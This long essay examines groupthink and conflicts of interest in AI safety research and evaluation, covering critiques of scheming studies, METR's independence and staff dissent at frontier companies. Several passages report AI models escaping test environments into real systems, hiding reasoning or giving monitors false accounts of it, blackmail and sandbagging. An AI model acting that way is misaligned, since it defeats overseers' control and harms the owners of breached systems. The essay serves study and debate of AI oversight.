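Nobody has measured r among a company's staff, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The formula also concerns shared errors rather than shared opinions. If 100 engineers agree that a bridge will stand because each of them has checked the calculations, their agreement is a good sign. In addition, a few executives make a company's decisions, rather than averaging their employees' views, and one person with a good argument can matter more than a hundred without one. The formula applies best when somebody cites the number of worried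 insiders as evidence that they are right.

Correlated error can arise among people who have never met but have read the same book. It differs from groupthink, which needs social pressure. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised that term in the 1970s to describe close groups whose wish to agree stops them from weighing alternatives.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, makes a hostile version of this case against the AI safety field. He argues that the loudest warnings about AI come from one internet subculture, whose alumni staff the companies, safety institutes and foundations that decide what "AI safety" means. He describes a social scene with overlapping friendships and funding, not a conspiracy. If he is right, the same warning from a company researcher, a non-profit and a grant-maker is closer to one opinion than to three.

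But the origin of a warning doesn't show that it is wrong, and some people, such as Geoffrey Hinton, reached similar conclusions by another route. If Hinton's errors were unrelated to the insiders' and no larger, his opinion alone would be worth nearly a third as much as the combined opinion of the 100 people in the example.

### Did the field give up scrutiny for speed?

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers have built a system that produces ideas quickly but lacks many of academia's checks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write.

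David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy and didn't want to. The first reason is the most troubling because it suggests insularity. Researchers who talk only to the people they work with are unlikely to find out who else is worth talking to.

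People who expect AGI soon also have less patience for slow review, which can make them less likely to learn if their timelines are wrong. This part of the problem comes from the communities' beliefs, but competition between companies has a similar effect on people who don't hold those beliefs.

Academic peer review has problems too. Overworked reviewers in machine learning have given papers to ChatGPT to review, and one major conference condemned the practice. Researchers of every kind now post their work online first, and according to Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research group FAR.AI, people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter already. So the peer review that safety researchers gave up was flawed. To measure how much they lost, someone would have to compare error rates in their papers with those in ordinary machine learning preprints.

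### The comparison with ape language research

The most detailed charge of groupthink comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

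The ape studies began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But researchers mostly wrote down the feats that impressed them, and had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. Some had raised the animals like their own children. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the exchanges between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange, and that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it.

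Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers and journalists rely on anecdotes, such as the story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. In that case, a researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing for the model. Many studies also lack a proper control condition. In one on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as would a model that simply follows instructions.

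The other two criticisms concern theory and language. Researchers haven't settled what would count as scheming, so they can mistake confusion for it. A model told to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down may waver between the two, and a paper may report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same experiment with desserts. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver just as much, but nobody would feel threatened. They also object to words that imply human intentions, such as "pretending", which one well-known paper used 137 times about a system that can play almost any role.

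They connect these weaknesses to the community, writing that most of the papers come from a "small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit group that already expected AGI soon, which creates a constant risk of bias and groupthink. This suspicion is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by checking whether community members' papers used fewer controls than outsiders' papers on the same subject. They also acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper and that the field is good at sharing data and code, and they say they want more rigour because they take the danger seriously.

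The critics also make mistakes. The paper reports in one place that models mentioned a hint they had used in 20–30% of cases, and in another that they failed to mention it in 20–30% of cases. The critics are also not fully independent of one another. Transformer quotes the groupthink passage at length, so counting the article and the paper as two separate findings is the error that the formula describes.

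Commercial pressure explains little of this case. Non-profits such as Apollo ran some of the best-known experiments, and a company has no obvious reason to announce that its own model resorts to blackmail. However, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that some sceptics think frightening stories advertise a product's power.

The same article describes events that have since made the worry harder to dismiss. In the summer of 2026, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. The dessert objection doesn't apply here because the systems were real. The incidents suggest that a small community with a common expectation had noticed something real, though they don't make up for the lack of controls in the 2025 experiments or settle what the models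 were "trying" to do.

### The argument over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in this work "misguided", and the publication Transformer quotes him as attributing the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle text, have complained that the newcomers ignore academic venues and so keep reinventing existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, joked in 2024 that academics had joined in anyway because there is free pizza, students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

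Survey evidence suggests that researchers' preferences were concentrated. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) found that alignment researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop suspect that people prefer the first two because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. Neither they nor Hendrycks are neutral critics. The three work for AE Studio, a company that wants to pursue neglected approaches, and Hendrycks has promoted a different way of studying networks.

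Of the disputes here, this one points most clearly to the communities' influence, because a few company leaders and donors can steer a small field by deciding which jobs and grants to offer. Commercial pressure probably plays a smaller part, though companies may have a mild reason to favour research on the inside of neural networks, since publishing it rarely embarrasses them.

But concentration isn't necessarily a mistake. If a model can hide its reasoning, looking inside it is one of the few ways left to check what it is doing, and many people could reach that conclusion independently. Companies can also change course. Around the time Transformer's article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work. When one company pulls back and another carries on, they are less likely to make the same mistakes than if both had followed the same trend.

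### What OpenAI allowed its researchers to publish

In OpenAI's review of publications, the narrowing seems to come mostly from commercial pressure. One former employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was right. He said the review influenced which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company may not let them publish.

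A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. One would expect the opposite bias if rationalists and effective altruists controlled what OpenAI published, since they tend to stress the downsides.

The timing also suggests a commercial cause. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said he had been fairly well insulated from the business side. According to Transformer, companies including OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their publishing rules from about 2022, as they began to sell products and compete harder. Accounts from one or two anonymous former employees can't establish how often OpenAI blocked papers. Still, outsiders who read only what a company publishes may think its staff are more uniform and more cheerful than they are.

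Community ties and commercial pressure can also combine. A researcher who can't publish a worrying result may tell friends at other companies, who will then know something that academics and regulators don't. The two groups' views will grow further apart, even though both are reasoning sensibly from what they have seen.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best-known recent act of dissent by a company employee. He worked on pretraining, which is capabilities work. According to Duncan, he gave up shares that would have vested two months later, which makes it hard to argue that he was posturing.

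The reaction of Coxon's colleagues was more unusual than his resignation. Fortune reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Dario Amodei also said that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but under the plan he then published, the company would keep building. Paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts.

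The episode is probably most useful for suggesting that people at Anthropic can agree about the risks of AI and still disagree about what the company should do next. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei all thought that AI could cause a catastrophe soon, but one resigned, one stayed to work on the problem and one ran the company. A survey only about risk would have missed that disagreement.

Anthropic evidently tolerates a good deal of open criticism, since few companies would be comfortable with a senior researcher telling the public that they have no plan. But a chief executive who agrees with his critics can also make their criticism less effective, because there is nothing left to argue about and the work continues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the heads of frontier companies began calling for a slowdown within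 days. Whether they meant it depends on whether their companies slow down when doing so would cost them money.

Resignations also narrow the range of views among those who stay, as in Schneider's account of attrition. Commenters on LessWrong have argued about whether someone at OpenAI who distrusts the leadership should leave. One thought it reasonable to stay and resist by slacking off, playing office politics or becoming a whistleblower. The same commenter guessed that most AI engineers are there mainly for the money. If so, the argument applies only to a minority.

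### Employees who think their own models are unsafe

In November 2026, a reporter found deep divisions at both OpenAI and Anthropic, three years after nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter that made them look united. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it.

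The staff disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others said the companies should stop training new models. They also argued over whether to keep the best models for internal use and never release them. Several employees thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. These answers are consistent with what the employees said, and suggest that managers and staff were debating the same question.

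It is hard to tell how common these opinions are. The sources were anonymous, not all worked at the companies, and they numbered only two dozen, while the two firms employ roughly 10,000 people. Mills was also looking for people who were alarmed, and an engineer who thought the danger exaggerated would have had little reason to call her. The views in the article range from "this is dangerous but fixable" to "stop", a narrower range than among AI researchers in general. Some of the companies' thousands of employees surely think the worry is overblown, but they rarely appear in reports like this one.

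Fear of the consequences could also hide disagreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. By mid-2026 it was inviting staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division to take an anonymous survey about their concerns, the obstacles to raising them and what happens when they do. Every question is optional, including the employer's name. AIWI has promised to publish a report but says it will not rank companies. People with a grievance are probably more likely to respond, so the survey should describe the obstacles better than it measures how many employees face them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made others more careful about what they say, so a study of how freely people speak would be especially useful now.

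### Critics within the communities

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are rationalists and effective altruists. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges.

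The Center for AI Safety was behind the statement, although in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it described itself as having joined a coalition. In the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that the Center had led the effort and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

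The signers have little in common. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, the best-known effective accelerationist. Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, also signed, as did Rumman Chowdhury, who comes from AI ethics, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer AI Impacts' survey because he found its questions too "doomer". Soares wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence and Verdon wants faster progress, so they almost certainly signed for different reasons.

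Agreement among people with such different backgrounds should count for more than agreement among friends, but for less than if they had arrived at the statement separately. They signed a text that somebody had written, perhaps because they agreed with different sentences in it. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The best-known signers work outside Anthropic, so the statement is very weak evidence of what Anthropic's employees think.

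Long before the share listing, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum published a detailed case against Anthropic. The contributor argued that the company's leaders had given early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. The contributor also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy and lobbying against strict regulation, and asked employees to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

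The post quotes someone who had raised the frontier issue with several Anthropic employees at a social gathering. Some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment. The group agreed that the misunderstanding was odd and moved on. The person quoted later regretted letting it drop and was disappointed that the employees had done the same. Being friends with insiders let this person question them, which most critics never get to do, but it may also have made it awkward to keep asking.

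### People misjudge what their own community believes

Members of both communities appear to hold more varied views than they think. In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists, asking what they believed and what they thought their community believed.

Berg and colleagues found that the alignment researchers misjudged one another's views on several important questions. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Most saw no basic conflict between making AI safer and making it more capable, yet predicted others would see one. They also overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how much their peers valued high intelligence over qualities such as hard work and getting on with people. But they accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues found promising, perhaps because people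 discuss research plans openly every day.

The effective altruists made a similar mistake about their own movement. They predicted that other members would rate AI and existential risk highest, at an average of 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. As a group, they rated global health, animal welfare and research into priorities as the most promising causes. Their predictions matched the movement's spending better than its members' views, so they may have inferred those views from what the largest donors funded.

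Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Many people privately hold one view, but each thinks the others hold a different one, so nobody speaks up. A community can then act as if its views were narrower than they are. A young researcher who thinks AGI is 15 years away, but believes everyone else expects it in three, may choose a quick project over a slow, ambitious one. Her choice will then reinforce her colleagues' mistaken impression that everyone expects AGI soon.

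The survey has weaknesses. AE Studio recruited almost all respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and one commenter suspected that most were junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work and about three-quarters had been doing it for more than a year. The respondents included at least one person from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but there are no separate results for the companies. Respondents wrongly thought their colleagues expected short timelines, but AI has advanced so quickly since 2024 that those timelines may prove more accurate than the longer ones they themselves held.

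### Which views are scarce?

Social scientists, conservatives and people from outside North America and Europe appear to be rare in the AI safety field. In AE Studio's survey of roughly 125 alignment researchers, men outnumbered women about nine to one, and only four respondents called themselves conservative. More than 55% agreed that the field should draw on more disciplines, though they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about it. Respondents wanted more input from subjects such as psychology, neuroscience, law, sociology and philosophy.

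Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies that involve human subjects, and interviewed 17 of them. Those with a technical background tended to value such studies less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. But several technical researchers criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single score, so prejudice doesn't fully explain the pattern. Shortages of time, money and participants also discouraged researchers from running these studies. About 71% of the respondents worked in academia, so the findings apply to companies only by analogy. Only about 9% were based outside North America and Europe, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly at one international conference.

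Bo and colleagues give an example of what the missing disciplines could have contributed. Engineers working on explainable AI spent years on methods that show users why a system made a decision, assuming this would help people use it well. When other researchers tested the methods on people, they found that explanations could lead users to trust the system too much and make worse decisions. A psychologist on the team from the start might have asked for that experiment much earlier. The case also illustrates correlated error, because the engineers all had the same untested belief about users.

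Labour and religion are harder to assess because there seem to be no published figures on employees' faith or attitudes to unions. One hint about labour is that almost none of the frontier researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed could advise an ordinary teenager about careers. A trade unionist might not have had an answer either, but would probably have spent years on the question. Most of the world's people belong to a religious tradition, and these traditions have long experience with some of the questions the companies now face, such as what people owe to beings they have made. Companies could learn from them without accepting their theology.

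Hiring a few such people may not change much unless their opinions carry extra weight. Suppose a company has 90 insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, and it hires ten outsiders whose errors have the same correlation with one another but none with the insiders'. If all 100 opinions count equally, their average is as accurate as that of about 4.0 independent people, up from 3.2 before the hires. If the two groups' averages count equally instead, the figure is about 5.9. The calculation assumes that the outsiders are as accurate as the insiders, which won't be true of every subject. A sociologist should have more influence over a study of how people use chatbots than over the design of a training run.

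Outside advice has changed some decisions about how models behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic later used one of the resulting principles, about respect for disabled people, in training Claude 3. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65–80%. Both accounts come from the companies. Employees are now arguing about decisions on whether to train or release models, and it is much harder to find public examples of a theologian, union or social scientist changing one of those.

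### Do the chatbots give effective altruist advice?

Claude and Gemini models tied for the highest average score in a May 2026 test of how far chatbots' answers reflect effective altruism (EA). If employees' values had influenced their products, one might expect Anthropic's models to score highest. A contributor to the EA Forum asked ten versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok where they would give money and which jobs were morally best, and scored each answer from 0, for no sign of EA ideas, to 3, for recommending EA by name. Five of the ten answers about money and seven of the ten about jobs scored at least 2. Averaged over both questions, the Claude and Gemini models each scored 1.8, ChatGPT's scored 1.5 and Grok scored 1.0.

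The tie is evidence against deliberate influence by Anthropic's staff, since Google has much weaker links to the movement. The contributor thought EA's answers to some broad moral questions had become a kind of common sense. Another explanation is that few people outside EA write about where to give money in general, so a model trained on the internet will draw mostly on EA sources when someone asks.

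Within days the contributor added a warning that the results depended more on wording than first appeared. When the contributor's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked about money in her own words, the answers sounded less like EA, though she was also using the free versions. Another reader wrote a prompt about a parent who had taken a son to hospital and now wanted to do more for others, and Gemini's replies contained nothing resembling EA. Because the results change this much with the wording, the test can't reveal much about the people who built the models.

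## Are the companies' outside reviewers drawn from the same circle?

Several of the outside reviewers come from the same circle, and METR is the best-documented case. The non-profit has six people working inside Anthropic and is one of four groups reviewing OpenAI from within. Its founder, much of its early money and some of its staff came from the network that also supplied staff for the companies' safety teams. METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic's evidence more sharply than a compliant reviewer would, while agreeing that the risk was low. The companies still control what reviewers see and can remove some of what they write.

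### METR's ties to companies and funders

METR tests what AI agents can do and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and says she later sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI's staff. Christiano is a former Anthropic trustee and is now on OpenAI's board. Transformer reported in 2025 that he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and that METR had hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

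According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded Christiano's centre, which was METR's parent organisation. METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had also funded. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the RAND money would end up, but admits to having no proof. METR also reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was co-written by Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

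METR's current donors are more varied. METR lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, which gave it its first large grant. But METR also lists Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, the main donors behind those two, were both early investors in Anthropic.

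METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. On LessWrong, someone who hires for METR once said that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full time on technical AI safety. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the AI safety scene for four to eight years. Both could be right, since people can spend years in the scene before getting a job in it.

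Some evaluators also have ties to competitors of the companies they assess. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four assessors in November 2026. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

### What can the embedded reviewers see and publish?

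On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company has given them hardware and desks, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

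OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR's first large report under the new terms at Anthropic, examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

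This is better than silent editing. It also makes METR's independence matter more, because readers who can't inspect the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement of it.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank examiners work for a government that can punish a bank, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Another problem is scale, since METR has about 35 employees, and six reviewers at a company of 5,300 is about one for every 880 employees. METR itself used to discourage such comparisons. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* said METR had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

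### Three policies on taking money

The evaluators disagree about which kinds of money are safe to accept. The table compares METR's published rules with those in Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fees from AI companies | Has accepted none | Allowed if disclosed, but no paid evaluations so far | Generally asks for a market rate, never dependent on the result |
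| Gifts from company staff | Refuses them | Accepts and discloses them | No published rule |
| Free use of models or computing | Accepts it | May accept it, with disclosure | No published rule |
| Reviewers with a conflict | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone who works for the company or has a significant financial interest in it | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company |

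Apollo charges the companies it evaluates, as financial auditors do. The fee gives the evaluator a reason to please its client, but it also means the evaluator doesn't have to depend on donors who may hold shares in the client. METR doesn't charge fees, but Gyges objects that it accepts millions of dollars' worth of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Accepting some free tokens is unavoidable, since evaluators have to use a model to test it. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and it could pay for those.

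METR now refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction, but its rule used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from company employees, as long as these made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers.

Several evaluators belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose common standard is AEF-1. Bak-Coleman criticises the standard because its question about reviewers' employment covers only jobs held at the company during the evaluation. METR could therefore correctly answer "No" even though one of its reviewers was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment. METR doesn't seem to have hidden these discussions, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures. In another case, Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then helped with its *Frontier Risk Report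 (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI and three other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his recent job at OpenAI.

Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding. But a reviewer who hopes to be hired has an obvious reason to please the company, and the standard should at least include a question about this.

### How METR has judged Anthropic

In three reviews published in 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions but found fault with much of the company's reasoning. If METR shared Anthropic's blind spots or feared losing access, it would probably have accepted the reasoning too.

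The first review, by METR (2026), appeared in May and concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

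The October review was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

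The embedded team had no part in this review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, under older terms that let the company veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR said the company's feedback changed none of the review's conclusions.

In November, with far more access, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

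The criticism is stronger evidence of independence than the agreement is of bias. An independent reviewer would also agree that the risk was low if it was low, but a reviewer afraid of losing access would be unlikely to publish the sentence about inadequate evidence. Still, METR has yet to tell Anthropic publicly that a model's risk is unacceptably high, which would be a harder test of its independence. The criticism also doesn't rule out shared errors, since two groups may argue over a survey's sample size and still overlook the same danger.

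Outside review has also helped Anthropic find an incident simply because staff had to gather records for the reviewer, METR, whose opinions played no part in the discovery. Before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

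### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

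The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee may have permission to work with an evaluator and still share something the permission doesn't cover, and a company may enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. To choose between the accounts, one would need to know what information the researchers passed on, what they were allowed to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by other staff.

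Korbak and Balesni knew outside evaluation well, since in 2025 Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. People with that background can tell an evaluator what to ask for, which is the main benefit of a close network. They may also be more comfortable talking to evaluators than their employer's lawyers would like. OpenAI's November agreement with METR should clarify who may say what, though it also gives OpenAI more say over the subjects discussed.

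### Company shares and staff donations

Donations may become a more important tie between the companies and their reviewers than friendships. Effective altruists who joined Anthropic early now own valuable shares, many of them intend to give money away, and some of the charities they favour study or evaluate AI companies.

Most of the large figures are either paper wealth or promises, such as the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. If each of the about 600 employees whose shares were worth over $100 million at the first traded price gave away $1 million, the total would be $600 million, but staff usually can't sell shares straight after a listing. By comparison, Coefficient Giving gave over $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer.

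Records of gifts actually made are much scarcer, and Transluce has published the clearest ones. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce might evaluate either company, and it now assesses OpenAI, whose main rival is Anthropic. It deserves credit for disclosing the donations, but its definition covers only people employed at the time of the gift, so it would leave out former employees who still hold shares.

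Two other large sums came from a foundation and a company, not from staff donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Dario Amodei cited his company's contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued in early 2026 that staff donations could weaken oversight even if every donor was sincere. Groups whose work suits Anthropic would tend to grow, and those that want binding limits on it would tend not to, without anyone ordering it. The contributor's tests of this argument included whether money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and whether METR grows more slowly than evaluators closer to the company. This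 might not happen, because governments and older foundations are also spending more on AI safety, and Anthropic's employees don't all support the same causes. METR's refusal of staff gifts protects its independence but could leave it smaller than less strict evaluators.

Rules about owning shares don't remove the whole conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that giving up their own shares would barely change their charitable reasons for wanting the company to succeed, because colleagues' shares would pay for the same causes. An evaluator who owns no shares but hopes to see those causes funded has a similar, though weaker, reason to want the company to succeed. The employee said their charitable motive never seemed to affect their decisions, and that the people around them probably distorted their judgement far more.

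### Would other professions' rules work here?

Defenders of these arrangements point out that few people can assess a frontier model, and most of those who can have worked at an AI company, been trained by someone who has, or taken money from one of a few donors. Companies also share more with people they trust to be discreet, and METR staff have described companies' willingness to share as a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, though the ties still look like conflicts of interest.

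Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. An accounting firm with no social ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities would be more independent than METR, but it would have no accepted standard to apply.

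These are good reasons to let people with ties do the work. They are much weaker reasons for leaving the ties unmanaged, especially now that politicians are deciding whom to trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had already attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism. Other professions with small pools of experts have several ways of managing such ties:

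| Remedy | Example from another profession | Possible rule for AI evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant | List recent jobs, consulting, job talks and major donors' shareholdings |
| Recusal | Heart specialists with ties to a competing company may discuss a guideline but not vote on the parts affected | Let conflicted experts explain the evidence but not decide the conclusion |
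| Cooling-off period | A US audit firm can't audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on its audit in the past year | Bar reviewers from joining a company for a year after assessing it |
| Rotation | Lead partners on US listed-company audits step down after five years | Replace lead reviewers, or whole organisations, at fixed intervals |

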